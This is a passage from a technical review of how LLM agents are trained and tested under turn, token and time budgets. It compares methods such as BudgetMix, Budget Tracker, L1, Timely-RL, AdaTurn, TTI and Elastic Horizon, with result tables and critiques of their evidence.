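| DeepCoder-MT | 67.3 | 38.5 | 22.9 |
| FrozenLake | 65.7 | 51.3 | 38.6 |

The trained model had a similar advantage with errors that agents had made themselves. Starting from 191 BFCL runs in which an agent had just made a faulty tool call, it corrected the call on its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the untrained model. In one case, it removed an argument that the tool didn't support instead of repeating the call.

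Zhu and colleagues describe the artificial errors as proxies, and in DeepCoder-MT they may be unusually easy to fix. An agent normally continues only if its last program failed a test, so nearly every state after the first turn already follows a failure. The artificial errors differ in that another model has just made the code worse. If the better version is still in the conversation, the agent can recover by going back to it. The BFCL result is therefore more convincing evidence of ordinary error recovery.

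Near the start of a run, the trained model's actions were no better than the untrained model's, and sometimes worse, but they became better later on. This fits the low scores under tight budgets, since a cutoff at a quarter of the run removes the part where the trained model does best. However, late states come only from runs that haven't succeeded yet, so they include more hard problems and more earlier mistakes. The trained model's advantage in these states may come from those mistakes rather than from how late they occur in the run.

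A further analysis measured how probable each model's behavior was under the other. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the untrained model assigned similar probabilities to the trained model's individual actions and to its own. But it assigned the trained model's successful runs, as whole sequences, far lower probabilities than the trained model did. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training makes the model more reliable at combining ordinary actions into a long run. Small differences do compound quickly, since making each action 1.2 times as probable makes a particular sequence of 50 about 9,000 times as probable. However, the measure for whole runs also includes the reasoning text before each action, so some of the difference may be in how the model reasons rather than what it does.

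### How well the explanation holds

Scoring the best of eight attempts could produce a reversal even if single-attempt performance didn't decline. Suppose one model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, while another always solves the same 29% of problems and never solves the rest. With eight attempts, the first scores 34% and the second 29%, almost exactly the DeepCoder-MT results. With one attempt, the second solves nearly six times as many problems. The comparison of single actions makes this explanation less likely, because it uses averages, which don't favor a model for varying its guesses. But it measures the share of tests passed rather than problems solved, so single-attempt scores under each budget would settle the question more directly.

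Zhu and colleagues also told the models their budget in both training and testing, so the low scores can't come from the models not knowing the limit. But models trained with the full budget had seen two turns remaining only late in a long run, never at the start.

Another limitation is that all the models had at most 8 billion parameters, although the pattern also appeared in two models from outside the Qwen3 family. The DeepCoder-MT reversal was larger at 8B than at 4B, so there is no sign that scale removes it. But results from two small sizes are weak evidence about frontier agents, which may have much stronger first attempts.

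The structural bound addresses the objection that short budgets make tasks impossible, but neither it nor the comparison with untrained models shows that the training budget is the cause. Models trained on varied budgets under otherwise identical settings provide a more direct comparison, and they still outperformed the untrained models at a quarter of the budget.

An independent experiment suggests that the reversal isn't universal. Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions with up to five searches and then tested it with fewer. The table shows results on questions where the second search depends on the first.

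| Success (%) | Untrained, 1 search | Trained, 1 search | Untrained, 5 searches | Trained, 5 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 30.7 | 27.2 | 36.3 | 33.5 |
| Any of 64 attempts | 67 | 71 | 77 | 81 |

Under both search limits, the trained model led by four points with 64 attempts, and the untrained model was slightly ahead with one. In this test, the number of attempts determined which model did better, and the number of searches made little difference. But the test had only 100 questions, so the four-point lead is a difference of four questions.

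On questions that needed two independent searches, the trained model's single-attempt lead over the untrained model grew with the search limit, from about one point with one search to nine with five. This was mainly because the untrained model got worse when it could search more, solving 31.6% of the questions with two searches but 18.6% with five. A lead that grows with the budget can therefore mean that training prevented a decline, not that it taught the agent to recover from errors.

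The difference between the two studies may come from the tasks. Both models that Zhai and colleagues tested on the dependent questions gained little from searching more than twice, so skill at repairing a long run had little chance to help. A programming agent that revises its code up to ten times has many more chances to benefit from that skill.

### Actions that can't be undone

An agent that depends on correcting its mistakes is a poor fit for tasks where some mistakes are permanent. Zhu and colleagues give financial and database operations as examples. An agent might pay the wrong supplier, notice the error and then pay the right one. This run would pass a test that checks only whether the right supplier received the money.

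A larger budget doesn't solve this problem, because more turns may help the agent discover the wrong payment but don't bring the money back. On a task with ten irreversible actions, an agent with a 2% chance of getting each one wrong makes at least one permanent mistake in 18% of runs, and an agent with a 3% chance does so in 26%. The second agent could still have the higher success rate on ordinary tasks if it is much better at fixing its mistakes.

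The experiments don't show that training makes permanent mistakes more common. A bad submission in DeepCoder-MT does no lasting harm. FrozenLake is a better test because the agent can't recover from falling through the ice, but the average value of its moves combines falls with harmless detours. Counting falls separately, with both models starting from the same squares, would be a more direct test. The equivalent for an agent that handles payments or records is to count every wrong irreversible action in a simulation, including those in successful runs.

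## Telling the agent how much budget it has

A harness can tell an agent its budget, but the agent may still ignore the number, misjudge its own spending or overreact. Four checks help to establish whether an agent adjusts predictably:

1. Use rises with the announced budget, at least on tasks that reward extra work.
2. Use stays within the announced budget, so the agent submits before the harness cuts it off.
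3. Quality doesn't fall when the harness offers more.
4. All of this also holds for budgets outside the range the agent saw in training.

### Searches and tool calls

An agent's tool use can rise with its budget even if the agent isn't told what the budget is. Liu, Wang and colleagues show this in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) for agents that could search the web and open pages, with a separate limit on each tool. The table covers two models that were given no budget information and tested on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online.

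| Limit per tool | Gemini 2.5 Pro, searches | Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, searches | Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 22.8 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 14.0 | 12.4 | 28.9 | 9.7 |
| 100 | 14.2 | 12.6 | 29.9 | 10.0 |

Flash made seven more searches on average with a limit of 100 than with a limit of 30, although it had no information about the change. With the limit of 30, 43% of its runs used up their searches, and the higher limit let those runs continue. Pro rarely reached any of the limits, so its search count barely increased. To test whether an agent responds to an announced limit, an evaluator has to vary the announcement while keeping the enforced limit the same.

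Liu and colleagues added a component called Budget Tracker to the agent's prompt. After every tool result, it shows how many calls the agent has used and how many remain. With a limit of 100 calls per tool, it raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three search benchmarks. They also tested it on simulated customer-service conversations and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software issues. The table compares agents with and without the tracker under the same enforced limits. For web search, the limit applies to each tool separately, while the number of calls is the total across both tools.

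| Task and model | Limit | Calls, no tracker | Calls, tracker | Success, no tracker (%) | Success, tracker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 10.3 | 12.8 |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 47.8 | 55.5 |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 59.0 | 63.2 |
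| Coding, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 46.0 | 45.7 | 36.8 | 55.4 |
| Coding, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 53.6 | 55.1 | 63.0 | 70.0 |

As expected, the customer-service agent with the tracker made fewer calls than the uninformed agent under the tightest limit and slightly more under the looser ones. Its success rate rose with the limit.

The coding agent improved most, by 18.6 points with a budget of 50 calls, while using almost the same number of calls with and without the tracker. Without it, the agent used 46 calls on average, so the harness probably cut off many runs before the agent had finished. The tracker may have helped mainly by getting the agent to submit in time. The smaller gain with a budget of 70 calls fits this explanation, because fewer runs would need all 70.

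These comparisons don't isolate the effect of knowing the remaining budget, because the tracker's prompt also contains advice on how to spend it. In the search version, the advice is to run three to five varied queries at a time while at least 70% of the budget remains, and a single focused query once less than 30% remains. An agent that follows these rules will spend differently under different budgets without planning for itself. Testing one group of agents with only the remaining budget and another with only the advice would separate the two effects.

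BATS, the full system that Liu and colleagues built around the tracker, adds a planning checklist and a step that checks each proposed answer. The agent then continues, changes its approach or accepts the answer, depending on the result and the remaining budget. With 100 calls per tool, BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 24.6%. But it starts new attempts until the budget runs out, so it averaged 87 searches and about $1.10 per question, compared with 14 searches and $0.10 for the basic agent. When BATS stopped at its first verified answer, it scored 18.7%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from a harness that makes the agent keep working, although BATS also beat a vote among repeated ordinary attempts with the same budget.

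The version that stops at its first verified answer is more informative about whether the agent adjusts to its budget. On BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, this version used its tools more as the budget grew, and its accuracy rose from 29.8% with 3 calls per tool to 37.4% with 200. The basic agent reached at most 30.7%, and budgets above 30 calls per tool didn't help it. This is good evidence that tool use and accuracy can rise together over a wide range of budgets. It can't show whether the adjustment extends beyond the training range, because Liu and colleagues used finished commercial models and didn't control the budgets the models had trained with.

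### Obeying a stated number of tokens

A developer can also train a model to follow a stated budget. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They added an instruction to each mathematics problem to think for a certain number of tokens, drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. If the instruction asks for $n^*$ tokens and the model writes $n$, the reward in the first version, L1-Exact, is

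$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n^* - n|, \qquad \alpha = 0.0003.$$

A correct answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7, and a wrong answer of exactly the right length earns 0. The target changes from problem to problem, so the model has to read it and can't rely on a fixed stopping point the way Teknium and colleagues' model could.

L1-Exact has to fill the requested length even if it finds the answer early. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained it further to treat the number as a maximum. The reward for this version, L1-Max, is

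$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\cdot \operatorname{clip}\big(\alpha(n^* - n) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big).$$

A correct answer exactly at the limit gets a reward of 0.5, and shorter correct answers get more than longer ones. If $\alpha$ keeps the same value, a correct answer that is 1,000 tokens too long still gets 0.2, while a wrong answer within the limit gets nothing. This gives the algorithm a graded signal to learn from, but the model can sometimes get a higher reward by exceeding the limit.

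In tests on mathematics problems with requested lengths of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens, the average length was within about 3% of the target, and accuracy rose with the number of tokens. Following the length instruction reduced accuracy little, if at all. L1-Exact scored about 1% below a version of the same model trained with the same 4,000-token context but no length instruction, and L1-Max matched that version.

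Aggarwal and Welleck calculate L1's 3% error by averaging the lengths of all responses and comparing that average with the target. Long and short responses cancel out, so the figure doesn't show how often L1 stays within its budget. If a model were asked for 1,000 tokens and used 600 half the time and 1,400 the other half, its error would be zero even though half of its responses exceeded the limit. L1's response lengths on mathematics do cluster near the targets, but a user with a strict limit needs to know what share of responses exceed it.

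On general-knowledge, science and law-school admission questions, which weren't part of the length training, the error rose to 20–40%. The largest errors came mainly from requests for long reasoning on questions that needed hardly any. All four requested lengths were still within the training range of 100 to 4,000 tokens. Testing an unfamiliar budget would mean asking the same model for, say, 6,000 tokens.

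*HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the South Korean company NAVER, applies the same two rewards to longer budgets. Its training prompts state a maximum of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens. The model trained for about 300 steps with the exact-length reward, then about 100 with the maximum-length reward. With only five values, a model could learn a separate response to each instead of a general relationship between the stated number and the length of its reasoning. A request for 6,000 tokens would test whether it can follow budgets between those values, and a request for 32,000 would test whether it can follow budgets above them.

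### Advice and hard limits in Claude

Commercial models can receive several budgets at once, and only some are binding. Claude Sonnet 4.5's context awareness, mentioned earlier, tells the model how many tokens remain in its context window. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes a separate maximum for the model's reasoning, which Claude may not use in full, especially when it is above 32,000 tokens. Raising that maximum therefore allows Claude to reason for longer but doesn't instruct it to.

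Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a newer feature that sets a token budget for a whole agentic task, including reasoning, tool calls, tool results and the final text. The developer sets a total of at least 20,000 tokens, and the server inserts a countdown that only the model sees. The documentation calls this budget a soft hint. Claude may exceed it if stopping in the middle of an action would be more disruptive than finishing. The enforced limit is a separate setting, `max_tokens`, which cuts off the output of each request at a set number of tokens. A task can involve many requests, so `max_tokens` alone doesn't cap the task's total token use.

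The countdown includes each piece of text once, however often the harness resends it. The 60-turn run from the earlier example would therefore use about 36,000 tokens of its task budget, even though its model calls take in about 1.1 million tokens. If developers resend the full history and also lower the remaining budget themselves, the countdown falls too quickly, and Claude wraps up earlier than it needs to.

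An announced budget can also be too small for the task. Anthropic gives the example of 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding. Claude may then refuse the task, drastically reduce its scope or stop with a partial result. Refusing an impossible task can be sensible, but it makes usage harder to predict, because an agent that does less as its budget shrinks may at some point do nothing. The documentation recommends measuring how many tokens similar tasks use without a budget, then starting with a value that would cover 99% of them. It doesn't give figures for how often Claude exceeds a task budget or stops early because of one.

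### Keeping track of time

Time is harder to track than tokens because the conversation doesn't record it. The same 30 turns can take two minutes or two hours, depending on the hardware and the tools. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, write the total time of an $N$-turn run as

$$t_{\text{all}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(t_{\text{gen}}^{(i)} + t_{\text{tool}}^{(i)}\right),$$

where $t_{\text{gen}}^{(i)}$ is the time the model takes to write turn $i$ and $t_{\text{tool}}^{(i)}$ is the time the tool takes to respond. The agent knows neither in advance. If tools are fast, shorter reasoning leaves time for more turns. If they are slow, the number of turns is roughly the time budget divided by the tool's response time, so the agent should put more thought into each action.

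The best model can depend on how long tools take to respond. Suppose a small model takes 2 seconds per turn, a large one takes 5, and both have 600 seconds. If tools respond instantly, the small model gets 300 turns and the large one gets 120. If every turn also includes a 50-second tool call, they get 11 and 10 turns, so the small model's speed hardly matters.

Ma and colleagues found this pattern when they ran six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on four text adventure games. They varied the delay after each action from zero to about 50 seconds. In the game *Detective*, with no delay and a budget of 50 to 120 seconds, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. With the longest delay, the largest model was best in all four games. The three smallest models did poorly at every delay because their speed couldn't make up for their weaker play.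 The experiment shows why the delay matters, but it doesn't show that any single agent changed its strategy in response.

To test whether models adapt to a time limit, Ma and colleagues gave them a tool that reports elapsed time. The limit for each question was 75% of the time the model had taken on it without a limit. Qwen3-8B finished within the limit on only 30–48% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Qwen3-14B did so on 18–38%, but it called the timer on at most 10% of questions.

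They then trained Qwen3-8B in two stages. In the first, it imitated solutions written under various time limits, including a million reasoning examples from a larger model with access to the timer. In the second, called Timely-RL, reinforcement learning used the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if late} \\ r_f & \text{if on time but wrong} \\ r_f + r + \lambda \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{t}{T}\right) & \text{if on time and correct,}\end{cases}$$

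where $t$ is the time used, $T$ is the limit, $r_f$ is a small fixed reward, $r$ is the reward for accuracy, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the last term. During training, they also multiplied the model's writing time by varying factors to simulate faster and slower machines.

The table shows the percentage of questions finished on time with the 75% limit. MATH is a set of competition problems for school students.

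| Training | AIME | GPQA Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-8B) | 30.0 | 36.0 | 48.0 |
| Imitation | 46.7 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
| Imitation, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.3 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
| Imitation, then Timely-RL | 53.3 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. Timely-RL added nothing on MATH and 6.6 points on AIME, which is two questions if the test had 30, as the percentages suggest. Even the best version was late on almost half of the questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which had no time limit, removed most of the earlier gain on AIME and all of it on MATH. If that result holds in larger tests, developers would need to keep time limits in later training to preserve what the model learned about them.

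The fully trained model also reasoned for longer when it had more time, while ordinary Qwen models barely changed. But the sine term in the reward gives correct answers a larger bonus for using more of the time limit. An answer that takes half the limit gets 71% of the bonus, and one that takes 90% gets 99%. The longer reasoning therefore shows that the model learned to respond to the limit, but not that it reasoned for longer because the extra reasoning was worthwhile. L1-Max instead rewards brevity.

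More time raised scores in the games but made little difference on tasks that involved training machine-learning models, where the first few programs largely determined the result. The game scores are weak evidence of performance in unfamiliar settings, because all four test games were among the 16 training games.

### Running out despite a counter

An agent that can check its budget may still run out. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents 10 hours and 5 million tokens to label between 2.6 million and 5.6 million items. These budgets were far too small to send every item to a language model, so the agents had to build something that used less compute, such as a small classifier. They had tools for checking both budgets, and the prompt told them that the harness would stop the run when either ran out.

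Ten models attempted three tasks twice each, for 60 runs. The harness ended 21 of them because the tokens had run out, eight of them before the agent had delivered the required output file. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for four of the eight. In one run, its reasoning summary included a note about monitoring the budget to avoid exceeding it. The agent then started a script that sent thousands of items to the model one after another, and the tokens ran out soon afterwards.

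A countdown works less well against this kind of failure than against excessive web searches. Each search uses one unit of a search budget, and the agent can reconsider after each one. A script can use millions of tokens in one turn, so the agent has to estimate its token use before starting it. The agent could get a reasonable estimate by first trying the script on 20 items. The harness could also give each script its own token limit.

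The other 39 runs ended when the agent declared the task complete, and some of them went wrong in the opposite way. In one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened an input file that contained millions of items, saw the first 49 lines and overlooked a warning that there were more. It labeled 49 items and finished with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. More budget information probably wouldn't have helped, because the agent had misjudged the size of the task.

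### Changing only the announced budget

Changing only the announced budget is a stricter test than adding a tracker. Suppose an agent trained with a 60-turn budget faces tasks that usually take about 100 turns. The harness always allows 150 turns, but the prompt gives the limit as either 60 or 150.

| What the agent does | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| Wraps up by turn 60 when told 60, and works to about turn 100 when told 150 | It adjusts to the announced budget |
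| Wraps up around turn 60 in both cases | It has a stopping habit that the announcement doesn't override |
| Works to about turn 100 in both cases | It ignores the announcement, and a real 60-turn limit would cut it off |
| Gives up almost immediately when told 60 | It overreacts to a budget that looks too small |

The generous enforced limit matters because a cutoff at turn 60 would hide the difference between an agent that plans for 60 turns and one that ignores the announced limit. To test the effect of announcing too high a budget, the evaluator can take the runs with 150 announced turns and count those unfinished after turn 60 as truncated.

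To find out whether the training limit caused a habit of stopping around turn 60, the evaluator would have to give the same announcements to every agent in the grid of training budgets described earlier.

Cognition came close to this test when it switched to a 1-million-token window, which raised the budget the model expected while the cap on actual use stayed about the same. Sonthalia and colleagues ran another version by repeating the 21 runs that had exhausted their tokens. They still announced the 5-million-token budget but no longer stopped agents that reached it.

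Some scores rose sharply. At detecting AI-written text, Claude Opus 5's average over two runs rose from 0.713 to 0.929, on a scale where an uninformative answer scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 0.500 to 0.800 on the same task, and its score for extracting product details rose from 0.184 to 0.386. Its score for judging how well products matched search queries improved less, from 0.198 to 0.272. Of the 60 runs, 47 still scored clearly below the same model labeling items one at a time, compared with 48 before. Running out of tokens explains some of the worst results, but not the general shortfall.

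These results show less about whether the agents responded to the announced budget. Sonthalia and colleagues report the scores of the repeated runs but not their token use, so it isn't clear how many went past 5 million tokens. An agent that finished within the budget on its second attempt would have improved even with the limit in place. Because the researchers repeated only the runs that had used up their budget, some improvement is likely by chance alone. Repeating the same 21 runs with the limit still in force would show how much improvement to expect from chance.

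## Training across several budgets

An agent that always trains under the same limit never has to learn to act differently under another. Developers can vary the limit in two main ways. They can draw a new budget for each task and tell the agent what it is, which mainly addresses failures under tight budgets. They can also start with short episodes and lengthen them as training goes on, to try to teach the agent to use long runs while avoiding the instability of training on long episodes from the start.

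### A random budget for each task

BudgetMix, a method from Zhu and colleagues, makes one change to ordinary reinforcement learning. For a task $x$ with a maximum of $T_{\max}(x)$ turns, it uses up to ten candidate budgets, from 10% to 100% of the maximum:

$$\mathcal{T}(x)=\text{Unique}\left\{\left\lceil \tfrac{k}{10}\,T_{\max}(x)\right\rceil : k=1,\dots,10\right\},\qquad T(x)\sim\text{Uniform}\big(\mathcal{T}(x)\big).$$

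On BFCL, where the maximum is 24 turns, the candidate budgets are 3, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 17, 20, 22 and 24 turns. The prompt gives the total and remaining budget, and a run that exhausts its budget without succeeding gets a reward of 0.

All 16 attempts at a task share one budget. If one attempt had 24 turns and another had 3, the one with 24 would usually score higher, and a group-relative method would reinforce its actions just because it had more turns. For the same reason, the version of BudgetMix that uses GiGPO compares actions only between states with the same number of turns left.

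A reward of 0 for truncated runs is appropriate here because the budget is a real deadline in Pardo and colleagues' sense, and the agent can see it.

The earlier example of two coding agents suggests why an agent needs to know its budget. One writes a better first program, while the other is better at revising. If budgets are spread evenly from one to ten turns, the reviser succeeds 57% of the time on average and the other agent 47%. Training with hidden budgets would therefore still favor the reviser, despite its weaker first attempts. An agent that knows its budget can write carefully when it has one or two turns and rely on revision when it has more. Zhu and colleagues didn't test varied but hidden budgets, so it's unclear how much telling the agent its budget contributes.

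The experiments compared BudgetMix with training at the full budget on four tasks, with two model sizes and three algorithms. The table shows the average gain in percentage points and detailed results for Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO on the programming task DeepCoder-MT. Scores again count the best of eight attempts.

| Share of maximum budget | DeepCoder-MT, untrained (%) | DeepCoder-MT, full-budget training (%) | DeepCoder-MT, BudgetMix (%) | Average gain from BudgetMix, all tasks |
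|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 42.8 | 31.5 | 45.5 | +7.5 |
| 50% | 51.6 | 54.5 | 59.8 | +5.3 |
| 75% | 54.6 | 60.8 | 64.6 | +4.0 |
| 100% | 56.8 | 66.5 | 66.8 | +1.3 |

With a quarter of the budget, BudgetMix did better than full-budget training in all 24 combinations of task, model and algorithm. With the full budget, it did better in 22 of them, but by so little that Zhu and colleagues call the result parity.

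This is strong evidence that training only at the full budget caused much of the weakness at low budgets. The training settings were otherwise identical, and the full-budget agents were also told their budgets. On DeepCoder-MT, varying the budget during training turned the 8B model's 11.3-point deficit against the untrained model into a 2.7-point lead.

BudgetMix also prevented most of the decline in single-action quality that Zhu and colleagues found with full-budget training. Its average action score stayed stable or rose slightly. A likely reason is that a tenth of the DeepCoder-MT groups allow only one program, so in those groups the agent can't revise a poor first attempt.

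The tests included few budgets the agents had not trained on. DeepCoder-MT and the database task InterCode-SQL have a maximum of ten turns, so training covered every possible budget. The other two tasks include some new budgets. For example, a quarter of BFCL's maximum is six turns, which falls between the training budgets of five and eight. The gains there were also clear, so agents seem able to handle budgets between those they trained on.

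Zhu and colleagues did not test budgets above the training maximum, so their results don't show how an agent trained with up to ten turns would respond if told that it has 30.

### Learning to answer at the limit

AdaTurn, the image-searching agent from Liang and colleagues, also trains with random budgets, between 4 and 12 turns. Training also teaches it to answer when its turns run out, in four steps:

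1. The training system draws a budget for the question and starts the search.
2. If the agent requests another zoom on its last turn, the system discards the request and returns to the last valid state.
3. The system adds a sentence, worded as the agent's own reasoning, saying that the tool budget is used up and that it must answer from what it has found.
4. The agent writes an answer, and the system scores it for accuracy.

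If $Y$ is the original run, $h^-$ is the history before the discarded request and $\tilde a$ is the forced answer, the run that the algorithm trains on is

$$\tilde Y=\begin{cases} Y & \text{if the agent answers within } T_{\max} \text{ turns} \\ (h^-,\tilde a) & \text{if it requests a tool on turn } T_{\max}. \end{cases}$$

The score applies to the whole run, including the searches that led to the forced answer. Training therefore rewards gathering useful evidence early, even if the agent would otherwise have searched for longer.

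In the VisualProbe results given earlier, AdaTurn was far ahead of Mini-o3 at four turns and about level with it at 32. Other benchmarks show a similar pattern. The 4K and 8K versions of HR-Bench differ in image resolution.

| Accuracy (%) | Mini-o3, 4 turns | AdaTurn, 4 turns | Mini-o3, 32 turns | AdaTurn, 32 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 79.2 | 85.2 | 88.2 | 86.9 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 68.9 | 75.7 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
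| HR-Bench 8K | 63.2 | 71.1 | 73.3 | 73.4 |
| MME-RealWorld | 50.1 | 64.0 | 65.5 | 66.3 |

The method also worked on newer models. With Qwen3-VL-8B and four turns, AdaTurn scored 45.9% on the hard VisualProbe questions, compared with about 25% for the Mini-o3 recipe. With 32 turns, the two scored almost the same.

Liang and colleagues tried three variations on the training method. The first excluded the turns before a forced answer from the update, the second applied reinforcement learning only to the forced answer, and the third added a reward for correct formatting. All three beat Mini-o3 with four turns but did worse overall than the standard method, especially with more than eight turns. Training only the forced answer was worse than excluding the earlier turns, which suggests that the agent needs to learn how to search within a budget as well as how to answer at the end.

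These comparisons don't separate three possible causes of the gain at four turns: the test-time prompt that requires an answer, training on forced answers, and training on varied budgets. Giving Mini-o3 the same prompt on its last turn would show how much the prompt contributes without any new training. Training AdaTurn with a fixed budget would isolate the effect of varying it. It's also unclear how much information the agent gets about its budget before the last turn. Liang and colleagues say they put the budget in the prompt, but their published prompts have no place for it.

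The 32-turn test goes well beyond AdaTurn's training maximum of 12, but Mini-o3 did about as well with 32 turns after training with only six. Varied budgets therefore seem to have preserved the ability to use long runs without improving it. The four-turn result is at the bottom of the training range, so it doesn't show how well AdaTurn would do with two turns.

### Starting short and lengthening

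*Thinking vs. Doing* shows why a developer might lengthen episodes gradually. It trained web agents with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps, then tested them on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, with up to 30 steps. The agent trained with five steps learned quickly at first, but its performance later declined, and it often ended runs with many steps left. The 20-step agent learned slowly and at first treated going back or clicking random links as good actions because they had appeared in some successful runs.

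This is controlled evidence that a short training limit can make tool-using agents quit too early, even without a penalty for truncation. The training method taught the model to imitate only successful runs, so truncated runs had no direct effect. But every run that the five-step agent imitated had ended within five steps, and most WebArena tasks take around six. The short limit also left less data to learn from, which may explain some of the later decline.

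TTI, the method in *Thinking vs. Doing*, raises the limit during training. In iteration $i$, the limit is

$$h_i=\min(h_{\min}\cdot i,\;h_{\max}).$$

With a minimum of 10 steps and a maximum of 30, the multiplicative schedule raises the limit from 10 to 20 to 30. The additive schedule raises it by one step per iteration. After ten iterations, the success rate was 32.25% with the multiplicative schedule and 29.5% with the additive one. This is weak evidence for the multiplicative schedule, since the gap is less than two tasks on a 62-task test. The additive schedule had also only reached 20 steps by then, so the gap may reflect how soon each schedule allowed long runs more than how it increased the limit.

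The main experiment used Gemma 3 12B to compare TTI with fixed limits of 10 and 30 steps. It included the full WebArena benchmark and WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites.

| Success (%) | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.8 | 18.3 |
| Fixed limit of 10 steps | 59.1 | 23.8 |
| Fixed limit of 30 steps | 45.2 | 19.0 |
| TTI, 10 to 30 steps | 64.8 | 26.1 |

On WebVoyager, training with a 30-step limit from the start made the agent worse than the untrained model. Its runs soon became much longer, with a lot of aimless exploration. With the 10-step limit, runs kept getting shorter. TTI's runs also got shorter at first, then longer once the limit reached 30, as the agent learned to back out of dead ends and start new searches.

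A further test suggests that TTI reduced premature quitting. When the agent declared a task finished, the harness prompted it to check again. This raised success at every stage of training, but it helped most early on, when the agent was more likely to stop too soon.

The extra exploration didn't always help. TTI scored about 26 points below the 10-step agent on both Amazon and GitHub tasks, though there were only about 33 tasks per site on average. It sometimes ran an outside search when the site's own filters would have worked better, or repeatedly returned to the search page after a failed action instead of fixing the problem.

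Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, present a similar method, ScalingInter-RL. It starts with a short limit so the agent first masters basic skills and simple tasks, then raises the limit at regular intervals to encourage exploration. They report an average improvement of 33.65 points for open models, but this combines the effects of the schedule and the rest of their training framework. A comparison in *Elastic Horizon* tests a linear version of the schedule and gives better evidence of the schedule's own effect.

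### Letting results set the limit

TTI and ScalingInter-RL keep raising the limit until it reaches a maximum the developer chose in advance. *Elastic Horizon* raises or lowers the limit according to how many turns successful runs need. *Elastic Horizon* first trained agents under different fixed limits. On AppWorld, performance rose steeply up to about 30 turns and then leveled off, and on BFCL it leveled off from about 20. The tests included limits of up to 80 turns, but the benchmarks allowed at most 50. If that cap applied to these runs, the results for limits above 50 don't show how agents perform with more than 50 turns.

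The controller stores the lengths of the 100 most recent successful runs and finds their 90th percentile, $\hat B_t$. It adds some headroom $\Delta$ and moves the current limit $K_t$ part of the way toward the result:

$$K_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)K_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{clip}(\hat B_t+\Delta,\;K_{\min},\;K_{\max}).$$

The main experiments used $\Delta=10$, $\alpha=0.1$ and limits between 5 and 50. If 90% of recent successes took at most 37 turns, the target is 47, and a current limit of 40 rises to 40.7. The headroom $\Delta$ is essential because the controller has no data on successes that would have taken longer than the current limit. Without it, the limit shrank to about seven turns, and success on AppWorld fell from 39.5% to 15.4%.

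The comparison below used Qwen2.5 models. The stepwise schedule, based on TTI, raised the limit from 15 to 20, then 30, then 50. The linear schedule, based on ScalingInter-RL, raised it from 10 to 50.

| Training limit | AppWorld, 7B (%) | BFCL, 7B (%) | AppWorld, 14B (%) | BFCL, 14B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5 | 66.9 | 56.6 | 68.8 |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1 | 60.4 | 65.8 | 64.1 |
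| Stepwise, 15 to 50 | 37.3 | 55.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Linear, 10 to 50 | 36.2 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 70.2 |
| Adaptive | 39.5 | 71.6 | 77.9 | 73.6 |

The linear schedule beat both fixed limits in all four columns, scoring 1.4 to 5 points above the better one. This supports gradual lengthening, although the stepwise schedule beat both limits in only two columns.

The adaptive limit did best throughout, but its lead isn't always convincing. On AppWorld with the 7B model, it beat the stepwise schedule by 2.2 points, while results for each method typically varied by two to three points between training runs. The largest lead, about ten points with the 14B model, comes from a single run of each method.

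The adaptive method also depends heavily on its settings. On AppWorld, the 7B model's success rate was 12.1% with a headroom of 5, 39.5% with 10, and 25.9% with 15. A developer would still have to tune the controller, which *Elastic Horizon* presents as a replacement for choosing a schedule by hand. The turn limit also kept changing late in training. On AppWorld, it ended at about 28 turns, with a standard deviation of almost 13 turns over the last 50 training steps.

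The evidence for more efficient training is clearer. The 7B model reached 50% success on AppWorld after 36 million tokens, compared with 50 million under the fixed 50-turn limit. The peak scores with the two methods were almost equal, at 56.9% and 56.5%, so the main benefit may have been faster learning.

The point where returns flatten also depends on what the agent has learned. An agent that rarely recovers from mistakes will have few successful long runs, so the controller will keep the limit low, leaving the agent little chance to practice recovering. A better-trained agent might therefore benefit from 60 turns even if the current agent's returns flatten at 30.

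### Comparing the approaches

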